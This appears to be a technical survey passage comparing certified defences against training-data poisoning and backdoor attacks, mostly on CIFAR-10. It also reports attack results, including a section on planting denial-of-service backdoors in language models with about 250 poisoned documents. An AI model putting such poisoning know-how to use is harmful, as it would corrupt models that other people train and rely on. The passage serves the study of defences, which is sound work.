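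The requirement is not much easier to meet than BagFlip's. Fully changing one colour value gives a trigger of norm 1, so at σ = 0.5 it falls in the last column. The required share with clean training data is 0.977, compared with 0.9815 for BagFlip at ρ = 0.9. The Gaussian certificate also covers faint patterns spread over the whole photograph, provided their norm is at most 1.

The formula loses some information by pooling the votes of all the networks. Suppose there are two classes and each of the 100 networks chooses "truck" on 90% of noisy copies. The pooled share is 0.90, which certifies 13 changes with a trigger of norm σ. But by Cohen and colleagues' formula, each network alone withstands triggers up to 1.28σ. If each network cast one vote for its majority class and the defender counted those votes as PECAN does, all 100 votes would be safe from the trigger and the radius would be 50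 changes.

Pooling works better than PECAN's count when the networks are uneven. If half of them classify 99.9% of noisy copies as "truck" and the other half classify 80% that way, the pooled share is again about 0.90 and still certifies 13 changes. Only half of the networks would pass the test individually, so PECAN's count would give a radius of 0.

### Noisy training with DP-SGD

The 2026 paper also certifies networks that train on the whole dataset. It uses DP-SGD, a private version of the usual method for training neural networks. At each step, the defender:

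1. draws a random batch, including each training image with a small probability γ;
2. calculates the change to the network that each image in the batch calls for;
3. shortens any change whose length exceeds a fixed limit;
4. adds the changes together, adds Gaussian noise and updates the network.

A poisoned image therefore appears in few batches, and when it does, its influence is limited and partly masked by the noise. Weber and colleagues also tried private training with RAB, but RAB's proof did not account for the noise added during training. In the 2026 certificate, all the protection against poisoned training images comes from this training noise, while Gaussian noise on the test image protects against the trigger.

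The proof considers every way to divide an attack of R changes into additions and removals, and requires the prediction to survive each one. This gives stronger certificates than using a single worst-case profile for all combinations, but the defender has to check R + 1 cases. The paper proves that the resulting bound on DP-SGD is the best possible without using the classifier's internal details.

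It also corrects a DP-SGD certificate that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. When a batch contains r changed images, they can shift the update by up to r times the limit for a single image, but the 2023 proof assumed that the single-image limit still held. Certified radii from the uncorrected formula may therefore be too large.

On CIFAR-10, the limit on each image's influence is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and γ is 128/50,000. At these settings, the paper finds that DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/γ, or about 1,172. Over 10 epochs there are about 3,900 updates, so R changed images shift the trained networks by about

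R · √3,900 / 1,172 ≈ R / 19

standard deviations. A trigger of norm σ adds another shift of one standard deviation, and the two combine by Pythagoras because their noises are independent. The following table uses this approximation to compare the required vote shares for two classes.

| Changed images | DPA, no trigger | DP-SGD, no trigger | DPA, trigger of norm σ | DP-SGD, trigger of norm σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
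| 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

DPA with 100 partitions needs less agreement than DP-SGD when there is no trigger, and about the same amount when there is one. Unlike DPA, DP-SGD has no fixed cut-off at half the number of partitions, and each of its networks can learn from all 50,000 photographs instead of 500. Training longer improves the network but exposes it to the poisoned images more often, so the shift grows with the square root of the number of epochs.

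With DP-SGD, votes again require a lot of computation, because each independent vote needs a newly trained network. If 1,000 networks voted unanimously, DP-SGD could certify at most 46 changes without a trigger and 42 with a trigger of norm σ, at an error rate of 0.001. The paper lists this computation as a limitation, though the defender can train the networks in parallel before any test images arrive.

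### The 2026 results on CIFAR-10

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* plots certified accuracy under backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 for DPA with 100 partitions and for 10 epochs of DP-SGD. The curves show accuracy against the number of images added or deleted, for several trigger sizes, but the paper doesn't print the percentages. With DPA, certified accuracy has to reach zero by 50 changes, whatever the trigger.

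Both kinds of training start from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The DPA networks then train for up to 400 epochs on images with the same Gaussian noise that the defender later adds to the test image. For DP-SGD, each image enters a batch as 50 randomly altered versions, which makes the noisy updates more useful. The defender also freezes the normalisation layers, because updating them from the training images would bypass the privacy protection.

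Pretraining probably makes a large difference. Partitions of 500 photographs are small for CIFAR-10, but a pretrained network already recognises edges, textures and many objects, so it needs fewer examples. The certificate then holds only if nobody poisoned ImageNet. PECAN trained its networks from scratch, so a higher curve in the 2026 paper wouldn't show that its proof is better.

A second set of experiments limits how much the attacker may change each poisoned training image and adds noise to the training images too. This attacker is closer to RAB's, but the paper tests this setting only on MNIST.

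### How much of the zero disappears

For some CIFAR-10 photographs where BagFlip's certified radius is zero, PECAN certifies a nonzero radius by checking the networks' weights, and the 2026 certificate does so by making votes on the test image take little computation. Neither raises the limit that partitioning sets for poisoned training images. With 100 partitions, even a unanimous vote certifies against at most 25 modified photographs if each can affect two partitions. That is one training image in 2,000, whereas Weber and colleagues' most successful attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned one in ten.

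Accuracy falls for three reasons. First, small partitions leave each network with little data to learn from. Second, both methods limit the choice of network: PECAN's verifier works only with simple networks, and the 2026 certificate requires networks that can classify noisy photographs. The 2026 paper lists the loss of accuracy among its limitations and states that better training methods should reduce it. Third, a defender who answers only when there is a certificate must leave many ordinary photographs unclassified, including 24% of the clean test images of aeroplanes and birds.

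## Defences that report larger radii on CIFAR-10, and what they guarantee

Some papers report much larger numbers against backdoors on CIFAR-10 than PECAN or the 2026 certificate. One gives an average radius of 962 training images, and another certifies 98% of the attacks it tests. None proves the full backdoor formula. Most compare two predictions for the same marked test image, one after clean training and one after poisoned training. The paper that certifies 98% of attacks proves that an alarm will sound, but not that the prediction will stay the same.

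### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the K training images most similar to the test image and returns their most common label. Jia, Cao and Gong, who had certified bagging, worked with Yupei Liu to certify this classifier too. One corrupted training image can replace at most one of the K neighbours, so the winner loses at most one vote and the runner-up gains at most one. The certified radius is

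radius = ⌈(K₁ − K₂ + t) / 2⌉ − 1,

where K₁ and K₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the winner would also win a tie. Suppose K = 5,000, with 2,800 neighbours labelled "truck" and 900 labelled "car", and "truck" loses ties. The prediction then survives 949 corrupted images. The attacker may add, delete or completely rewrite images and labels, and each of these counts as one change. The defender trains no networks and estimates no vote share, so there is no vote ceiling.

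Comparing raw pixels gives poor accuracy, as with RAB's nearest-neighbour version. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, instead compared the features that a pretrained network, CLIP, extracts from images. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Liu, Qu and colleagues also tried bagging, training 1,000 simple classifiers on CLIP's features.

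The evaluation used 5,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, scored first clean and then with a white 2 × 2 patch in the corner. The reported average radius leaves out misclassified photographs, which makes an inaccurate method look better than it is. The last column corrects for this by counting each mistake as a radius of zero.

| Method and features | Accuracy, clean images | Average radius, marked images | Average radius, clean images | Clean average, mistakes as 0 |
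|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, linear classifier on pixels | 35.8% | 20.9 | 21.2 | 8 |
| Bagging, ResNet-18 | 56.6% | 20.3 | 20.7 | 12 |
| Bagging, CLIP | 90.7% | 357.5 | 359.0 | 326 |
| Nearest neighbours, pixels | 22.9% | 187.3 | 187.8 | 43 |
| Nearest neighbours, edge directions | 32.7% | 163.3 | 164.2 | 54 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 86.5% | 962.2 | 929.4 | 804 |

With CLIP, both methods are far more accurate and certify much larger radii. The bagging result fits the earlier explanation that CIFAR-10 models need too much data, because classifiers built on CLIP's features can learn from very few images. A unanimous vote with bags of 100 certifies a radius of at most about 340 images, so an average radius of 359 means the bags held 50 images or fewer, about five per class.

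The nearest-neighbour average is higher for marked photographs than for clean ones. This is not necessarily an error, because the patch may make the classifier get some borderline photographs wrong, which removes them from the average.

### The same marked photograph on both sides

Liu, Qu and colleagues describe the radii for marked photographs as security against backdoor attacks. They prove A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′), where x′ is the marked photograph, but the full backdoor guarantee is A(D′, x′) = A(D, x), where x is the clean photograph. Their guarantee is therefore a trigger-less certificate applied to a photograph that contains a patch, and DPA's radii could be reported in the same way. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* likewise lists the nearest-neighbour certificate among those that don't cover joint changes to training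 and test data.

The patch barely changed the average radius of most methods, but this result covers only one trigger, a white square. An attacker can choose a different trigger, including one designed to confuse CLIP. All the neighbours and bagged classifiers depend on the same CLIP features of the test photograph, so such a trigger could change many votes at once, even with no poisoned training images.

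The missing half of the proof would be easy to add for raw pixels. Liu, Qu and colleagues measure the distance between two images by adding up the differences between their colour values. A trigger that changes one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change each distance by at most 1. Only training images whose distance is within 2 of the cut-off for the K nearest could then enter or leave the list. If two images differ by 0.2 per colour value on average, their distance is about 614, so a change of 1 is tiny. The defender could count the images near the cut-off and subtract their possible effect from the vote gap. But the raw-pixel classifier is right on only 23% of images. For the accurate version, the defender would have to prove how much a trigger can change CLIP's features, which again requires verifying or smoothing a large network.

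As with ImageNet pretraining, the certificate holds only if nobody poisoned the pretraining data. Liu, Qu and colleagues leave that threat out of their study. The radius of 962 covers only corrupted CIFAR-10 images, not images an attacker may have posted online before OpenAI collected the 400 million used for pretraining.

### Cert-SSB: a different noise level for each image

RAB adds equally strong noise to every image, while *Cert-SSB* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength for each one. An image close to the boundary between two classes is easily misclassified under heavy noise, but one far from any boundary can still be classified correctly with more noise, which can give it a larger radius.

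To show how much images differ, Qiao and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger and measured how far 2,000 poisoned images were from the nearest boundary. Most were within a 2-norm distance of 0.3, but many were much farther away. They also varied the noise on individual test images for a RAB model trained at σ = 1.0. One MNIST digit reached its largest radius, about 1.5, at σ = 0.8, and another reached about 1.3 near σ = 0.9.

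Cert-SSB starts with a model trained at one fixed noise level, then adjusts the noise level σ for each image in small steps, in the direction that increases the certified radius. It then trains several models on the training set with these individual noise levels and combines their predictions by vote. Qiao and colleagues report better certified performance than earlier smoothing defences.

These defences build on RAB's guarantee, so they do not cover the joint attack, a trigger shown to a model already trained on clean data, or changes to training labels. The radius is again the combined 2-norm of all the added patterns. If an attacker poisons 5% of the full MNIST training set, or 3,000 digits, a radius of 1.5 covers a pattern of norm 0.027 in each, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by seven brightness steps.

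Individual noise levels also complicate the proof. RAB's formula assumes that clean and poisoned images receive noise of the same strength, so it no longer applies, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. They instead store the certified region around each sample and adjust the regions so that they don't overlap, which prevents conflicting guarantees for neighbouring samples. However, poisoning can change the model that sets the noise levels, and therefore the noise on every training image.

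Even tiny changes to the noise levels matter. Gaussian noise on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55σ, which varies by only about 0.7σ from one draw to the next. Raising σ by 1% lengthens the noise by 0.55σ, which makes clean and poisoned runs about as easy to tell apart as a trigger of norm 0.78σ in that image would. If poisoning changed the noise on all 50,000 training images by just 0.01%, the effect would equal a combined trigger norm of about 1.75σ, out of the 2.46σ that 1,000 unanimous models can certify. A complete proof would have to limit how far poisoning can move the noise levels, or set them without using data that the attacker can change, and keeping the certified regions apart does neither.

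### CRFL: many clients and one shared model

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some clients can poison their data and alter their updates. CRFL (Xie et al., 2021) is a certified defence for this setting. Its radius is the largest 2-norm of a trigger for which the backdoored model still classifies a test image correctly.

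*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested CRFL on CIFAR-10 and two sets of simpler images. In the attack, malicious clients adjust their updates to resemble those of honest clients. Against three defences without certificates, the attack made the CIFAR-10 model give the attacker's chosen label to 79% to 84% of images containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 72% and 75%.

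Under this attack, CRFL could not certify any test image on any of the three datasets for a trigger norm above 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an ordinary image file, one brightness step in one colour value, has a norm of 0.0039. The certificates therefore don't cover any trigger that an attacker could store in such a file.

This result doesn't refute CRFL's proof, since a certificate covers only attacks within its radius. Yang, Li and colleagues found that the radius grew with more clients, which dilute the attack, and with fewer training rounds, which give the attacker less time.

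### CBD: a guarantee that the alarm will sound

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead certifies backdoor detection. The defender has only a finished model and a small set of clean images, and must decide whether the model contains a backdoor. The attacker may have controlled the entire training process, including the data, labels and code, which is more than any other certificate described here allows.

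The method checks whether a model predicts one class too often for noisy copies of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the defender picks one correctly classified image from each of the ten classes, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each and records the model's predictions. With moderate noise, a clean model's predictions are spread fairly evenly over the ten classes. A backdoored model predicts the attacker's target class for images that contain the trigger. If the trigger is small and the model has learned it well, the model also predicts that class for many noisy copies of clean images. The defender uses the largest class's average share of the predictions as the warning signal.

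To set the alarm threshold, the defender trains 100 clean models on the small image set and measures the same share in each. This takes about an hour on one GPU. The defender may discard some of the highest values as outliers, which makes the alarm more sensitive.

Let S be the threshold and Δ the 2-norm of the trigger. Let π be the share of noisy copies of a marked image that the model assigns to the target class, taken for whichever of the ten images has the lowest share. The alarm is certain to sound if

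Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S)).

This reverses Cohen and colleagues' argument. If the model assigns most noisy copies of the marked image to the target class, and the clean image is close by, it must also assign many noisy copies of the clean image to that class. At σ = 1.14, which Xiang and colleagues used in one CIFAR-10 experiment, and an illustrative threshold of S = 0.4, a trigger with π = 0.95 is certain to be caught up to a norm of 2.16. With π = 0.6, the limit is 0.58. Unlike a robustness certificate, this one covers larger triggers when the model has learned the backdoor well.

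### What the 98% covers

Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks on CIFAR-10 with trigger norms of up to 0.75. Each attack poisoned 2,250 of 20,000 training images. They kept only models in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell by at most two percentage points. CBD detected 49 of the 50 backdoored models, with a guarantee for all 49, and raised a false alarm on 6% of 50 clean models. These are the best results over a range of noise levels and outlier settings.

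The triggers were less varied than "random perturbation" suggests. According to the appendix of *CBD*, purely random patterns were too hard for models to learn on CIFAR-10, so Xiang and colleagues used a chessboard-like pattern and varied its strength. For larger triggers (norms between 0.75 and 1.5), the best certified rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%. *CBD* suggests that models learn a very faint trigger less reliably because the object in the photograph competes with it.

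A separate experiment shows how much the pattern matters. For each attack type, the table gives the share of 20 attacks that CBD certified on CIFAR-10, with the share it detected in brackets.

| Highest values discarded | False alarms | 2 × 2 patch | Chessboard | Blended noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 5% (50%) | 90% (100%) | 30% (45%) |
| 10% | 20% | 20% (75%) | 95% (100%) | 35% (55%) |
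| 20% | 25% | 25% (75%) | 100% (100%) | 40% (60%) |

The 98% figure is close to the chessboard results, but CBD certifies at most a quarter of the small patches that BadNets uses. A patch concentrates its change in a few pixels, and strongly changing a 2 × 2 patch can produce a norm of up to 3.46.

The 6% false-alarm rate is also measured rather than guaranteed. In the setting that produced the 98% figure, with 100 clean models and the top 20% discarded, the theoretical bound on the false-alarm rate averages 25%. The false-alarm rate in the second experiment was exactly 25%.

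A defender can't use the formula to certify a particular suspicious model, because Δ and π depend on a trigger that only the attacker knows. If CBD raises no alarm, the defender can rule out backdoors that meet the condition, but the model may still have one whose trigger is larger or less robust. CBD also misses WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly instead of adding a fixed pattern, and Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or target classes.

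They suggest that certified detection could eventually handle the strong attacks and certified robustness the weak ones, so that together they cover all attacks. On CIFAR-10, a wide gap remains. The 8 × 8 patch in PECAN's test on aeroplanes and birds can have a norm of up to 13.9, far larger than the triggers in CBD's certified experiments. PECAN gave no answer on most of the photographs with the patch.

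### Which numbers can be compared

The table lists these guarantees beside the joint ones. "Marked in both cases" means the proof compares two predictions for the same photograph, which contains the trigger both times.

| Method | Allowed change to training | Test image in the proof | Unit | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagFlip | one colour value per poisoned image | clean, then marked | modified images | no certificates, even at R = 0 |
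| PECAN | any images and labels | clean, then marked | insertions and deletions | some certificates, up to 50 changes with 100 partitions |
| 2026 certificate | any images and labels | clean, then marked | changed images, for a given trigger norm | some certificates, fewer than 50 changes with 100 partitions |
| RAB | pixels, not labels | marked in both cases | combined 2-norm | about 24% at a trigger norm of 0.1 |
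| Cert-SSB | pixels, not labels | marked in both cases | combined 2-norm | higher than earlier smoothing defences |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | any images and labels | marked in both cases | added, deleted or modified images | average radius of 962 |
| Bagging, CLIP | any images and labels | marked in both cases | added, deleted or modified images | average radius of 358 |
| CRFL | poisoned clients | marked | 2-norm of the trigger | none above 0.0035 |
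| CBD | the entire training process | none, since it certifies an alarm | 2-norm and robustness of the trigger | 98% of 50 attacks |

Only PECAN and the 2026 certificate can be compared with BagFlip's result of zero, after adjusting for how they count changes and for trigger size. The 2026 paper mentions two other kinds of joint certificate, one designed for language tasks and one that tracks worst-case bounds through every training step. It describes earlier joint methods as limited to simple training procedures or to specific models and tasks.

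The radii of 962 and 358 should be grouped with the trigger-less results. DPA's median of nine insertions or deletions is the closest published figure for comparison, but DPA used no outside data, and its median covers all test images, whereas the two radii are averages over correctly classified images. The fairest comparison is within Liu, Qu and colleagues' experiment, where CLIP raised bagging's corrected average from 12 images to 326.

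Cert-SSB can be compared with RAB if both use the same test images and the same combined norm. CRFL's 0.0035 can't be compared with RAB's limit, because that limit depends on the number of poisoned images and CRFL's attacker also controls the updates. CBD's 98% can't be converted to certified accuracy, because it is a share of attacks rather than of test images.

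## Whether the zero describes the model or the proof

BagFlip's zero on CIFAR-10 means the method proved nothing about those predictions. It doesn't mean an attacker can change them with one corrupted image or one altered colour value. Every prediction has a true tolerance, the largest amount of poisoning that leaves it unchanged whatever the attacker does. Certificates give a lower bound on this tolerance and successful attacks give an upper bound, and on CIFAR-10 the two bounds are far apart.

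Attacks and certificates also tend to concern different models. Most attacks target a single network trained in the ordinary way, while BagFlip certifies an ensemble. An attack that breaks the ordinary network with 20 images doesn't show that 20 images would break the ensemble.

### The classifier that fails just beyond the bound

No proof that uses only the vote shares can improve on RAB's bound for the same noise, and the same is true of Cohen and colleagues' radius for evasion attacks. Weber and colleagues show this for RAB by constructing, for any given attack outside the certified radius, a classifier that fails under that attack.

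With Gaussian noise, this classifier subtracts the original training set from the noisy one and measures how far the remainder points in the direction of the attacker's pattern. Below a threshold it answers "truck", and above the threshold it answers "bird". The threshold is set so that "truck" wins a share p* of the votes before the attack. If the attacker then adds a pattern of norm ‖δ‖ to r images, the share falls to

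Φ(Φ⁻¹(p*) − √r·‖δ‖/σ).

With p* = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and ten poisoned images, "truck" keeps 50.7% of the votes at a trigger norm of 0.080. At 0.085 it has 47.5%, and the prediction changes. RAB's certified radius is 0.081, between those two norms.

Nobody would train such a classifier, because it contains a copy of the clean training set and the attacker's exact pattern, and gradient descent has access to neither. Each attack also requires a different classifier. Since the vote shares can't rule out these classifiers, a better proof needs either different noise or more information about the models.

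Different noise can also weaken the certificate. Weber and colleagues prove that no certificate is possible if the clean and poisoned data can never produce the same noisy training set. Gaussian noise avoids this problem, but uniform noise may not. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 covers an interval 0.69 wide, so it can't certify a trigger that changes a colour value from 0 to 1, even with one poisoned image and unlimited models.

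### Trying every one-colour trigger

The extra information can be as simple as votes on other images. BagFlip's attacker on CIFAR-10 may change one of 3,072 colour values to one of three other levels, so each photograph has only 9,216 possible marked versions. A defender could collect the models' votes on all of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, so the figures here are calculated from their settings.

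When the training data are clean, the prediction withstands every one-value trigger if "truck" wins a majority on every version. If the defender divides the error rate of 0.001 among 10,000 photographs, ten classes and 9,216 versions, about 612 of the 1,000 models have to agree on each version. BagFlip's own proof requires all 1,000 to agree at ρ = 0.9, and at ρ = 0.95 it can't succeed even if they all do.

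The same list of versions would also give a radius for poisoned training images. Suppose plain bagging is used, with bags of 1,000 images and no noise, and about 71% of the models vote "truck" on every version. Jia and colleagues' formula then certifies the prediction on each version against five rewritten training images. Any joint attack within these limits gives the models one of those versions, so the prediction has a backdoor radius of five images.

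Some photographs would probably pass, but only an experiment could show how many. On at least 19.4% of the test photographs, 80% of DPA's models agreed on the correct class, and each of those models had also trained on 1,000 images. Changing one colour value would have to move about 9% of the votes to bring the agreement below 71%.

At the speed Cohen and colleagues report, checking one photograph for every one-value trigger would take about 23 minutes. Trying every colour at each pixel, one pixel at a time, would take under three hours. But changing any two colour values gives 42 million versions, and there are too many possible 8 × 8 patches to list. For one-value triggers, then, the need for near-unanimous votes comes from BagFlip's proof, not from the attack.

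### Attacks that have worked on CIFAR-10

The attacks in the next table all use the 10,000 training photographs of aeroplanes and birds. Zhang and colleagues ran the patch attack, and Weber and colleagues ran the others. "Private" means the network was trained with differential privacy.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 patch | 20 | ordinary | 95.5% |
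| One pixel, norm 1 | 1,000 | ordinary | 94.4% |
| One pixel, norm 1 | 1,000 | private | 95.7% |
| Four pixels, norm 1 | 1,000 | private | 27.3% |
| Pattern over the whole image, norm 1 | 1,000 | private | 33.7% |
| One pixel, norm 0.1 | 200 | ordinary | 11.8% |
| One pixel, norm 0.1 | 200 | private | 14.1% |

The patch attack puts an upper limit on how much poisoning an ordinary network can tolerate. For most marked photographs, 20 poisoned images (0.2% of the training set) are too many, and the attack might have worked with fewer.

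For very small triggers the limit is much looser. The successful one-pixel attack used 1,000 images. On the same two classes, BagFlip at ρ = 0.7 certified 34.6% of the photographs against ten images with one changed colour value each. Between ten and 1,000 images, there is no evidence either way. The weak attacks with 200 images don't narrow this range, because a different attack with the same number of images might succeed.

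Private training nearly eliminated the one-pixel attack on MNIST but made no difference on CIFAR-10. A defence that works on digits can therefore fail on photographs for reasons unrelated to certificates.

For RAB, the certificate and the attack can be compared on the same ensemble. Weber and colleagues took test images on which a one-pixel trigger of norm 0.1 had fooled an ordinary network, and counted how many of them RAB classified correctly and how many it could certify. The last column gives the result for Activation Clustering, a defence that removes training images with unusual internal activations but offers no guarantee.

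| Dataset, ten classes | RAB, correct | RAB, certified | Activation Clustering, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 38.6% | 15.9% | 44.7% |

No proof about this ensemble could certify more than 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images, because the ensemble misclassifies the rest, either under the attack or even without it. RAB's black-box proof reaches more than half of that limit. The remaining 18 points could be due to a weakness in the proof, or stronger attacks of the same size could exist. Even a perfect proof would leave most of these images uncertified, and the models are responsible for that, since RAB misclassifies 43% of even ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

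### 250 documents and the trouble with percentages

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model changes with the model's size. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to plant a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce useless text when a trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents reliably planted the backdoor at every size, and that no attack succeeded with 100.

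The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Despite this 22-fold difference, the attack worked equally well.

A radius stated as a percentage therefore allows very different numbers of poisoned documents at different scales. If the documents have similar lengths, 0.001% is about 70 documents for the smallest model and about 1,560 for the largest. Seventy is below the number that failed, while 1,560 is six times the number that succeeded. An ordinary training run could perhaps meet that guarantee at 600 million parameters, but not at 13 billion.

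The number of poisoned examples is a better measure of poisoning for models trained on all the data, such as RAB's. Percentages suit bagging and partitioning, whose radii grow with the training set. The 250-document result doesn't contradict the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which is about the best possible defence, not ordinary training.

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs may not stay nearly constant across model sizes in fine-tuning. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes attacks on three sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, fine-tuned on a dataset about emotions. Poisoning 3% of the examples was enough for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the 13-billion model needed at least 5% and the 30-billion model at least 10%. The paper suggests that larger models need more examples to memorise the backdoor.

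### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Data Poisoning*, asked when a backdoor is possible. A linear classifier for MNIST, for example, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The corner pixels are black in every digit, so their weights have no effect on ordinary images. An attacker can use a corner pixel as the trigger, because a large weight on that pixel fits the poisoned images without changing any other prediction. If every weight already mattered for clean digits, the classifier couldn't fit the poisoned images without making mistakes elsewhere.

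Manoj and Blum call this spare room the memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from clean data, that a class of models can label in every possible combination without changing its predictions on clean data. A backdoor can succeed without harming accuracy on clean data only if the capacity is above zero, and in that case some trigger works once the attacker adds enough poisoned examples. The number their theorem gives as sufficient depends on how complex the class of models is, but not on the number of clean examples.

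The second part fits the finding about 250 documents. The dependence on complexity fits the fine-tuning results but not the pretraining results, where a 22-fold increase in parameters made no difference. Neither experiment tests the theorem directly, because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum.

The worst-case procedures in black-box proofs have unlimited spare capacity because they can react in any way to a single colour value. A proof that examines the training process can take into account the network's actual capacity.

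### Following one network through its training

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gave the first deterministic proof of this kind that covers the training data and the test input together. The defender trains one network and keeps an interval for each parameter. After every training step, the interval contains all the values the attacker could have caused. The prediction is certified if every network within the intervals gives the right answer for every allowed test input.

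The attacker may change every feature of every training example, but only slightly. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two crescents, FullCert certified 75% of the test points against changes of 0.001. For the MNIST digits 1 and 7, it certified 60% against changes of 0.0001. Guessing would be right about half the time on that task. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is a fortieth of one brightness step, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file.

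The radii are small mainly because the intervals keep growing during training. Suppose a parameter lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a training step subtracts half of it. The result must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, a range half as wide as the original. Interval arithmetic treats the parameter and the amount subtracted as unrelated, so it gives a range from 0.1 to 0.4, which is 50% wider than the original. Lorenz and colleagues show that the widths add up at every step, and that the bounds begin to diverge once an interval contains the best value of its parameter.

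Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, avoid this within each step by solving an optimization problem for the smallest and largest value of every parameter. On Two-Moons with changes of 0.01 to the training data, certified accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 71.5% for FullCert. With changes of 0.0001, the two methods were about equal. The amount of computation rises steeply, though. In the first two training steps, the solver explored four branches for batches of ten examples and changes of 0.01, but 174,552 for batches of 100 and changes of 0.1.

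*Abstract Gradient Training*, another group's interval method, also limits how many examples the attacker may change. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* applies it to a small convolutional network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. The defender trains most of the network on clean data, then fine-tunes only its last part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a possibly poisoned class. It took about 600 wrong labels per batch to lower the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

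That number is far larger than any radius for CIFAR-10, but the backdoor result on the same scans is weak. Certified accuracy dropped below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel of the test scan by 0.009, even without poisoning. As with BagFlip on CIFAR-10, changes to the test input alone removed most of the guarantee.

On MNIST with flipped labels, the method calculates its bounds in seconds, while training DPA's 3,000 models takes about 20 hours. But DPA certified more digits at every number of flips. Bounds on the training process might also strengthen DPA, much as Mohgaonkar and colleagues' proof does for flipped labels.

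### How much of the uncertainty comes from the proof

*Abstract Gradient Training* measures how loose the interval bounds are on a very small problem. The classifier has ten parameters and is trained on 128 points, and the attacker may flip one label. The table gives the combined width of the ten parameter ranges under four methods.

| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
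| Exact within each batch, intervals in between | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact over five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact over the whole training run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The researchers also trained the classifier with each of the 128 possible flips. For every parameter, at least one flip reached the limit that the exact method calculated. The exact widths therefore describe the model, and the interval method overstates them 22-fold. Calculating exactly within each batch, as MIBP-Cert does, removes less than half of the excess. Most of the excess arises because the proof discards information between steps about how the parameters depend on each other.

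*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* extends the exact method to predictions on test data. Its solver approaches the true tolerance from above by finding working attacks and from below by proving certificates. On 100 points from a dataset like Two-Moons, the two bounds met within an hour for up to five flipped labels. Earlier interval-based methods certified 0% of the test points in all of the paper's experiments, so in those experiments, at least, the zero reflected the limits of the proof method rather than the model.

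All the models there are linear, and the largest training set has 320 examples. An exact description of a neural network's training needs a yes-or-no variable for each combination of neuron, training example and pass through the data. For a network with 1,000 neurons and ten passes through CIFAR-10, that is 500 million variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Interval bounds are fast enough for larger networks, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and needs deep networks and many training steps, each of which makes the bounds looser.

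Kernel methods avoid following the training steps one by one. A network's training becomes easier to predict as the network gets wider. In the limit of infinite width, its output depends only on fixed similarities between examples, called the neural tangent kernel. A proof can then use these similarities instead of tracking millions of changing parameters. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) does this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as linked web pages. Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied the approach to CIFAR-10, but only for flipped labels. The certificates are exact for the infinitely wide network, but a real, finite-width network may behave differently.
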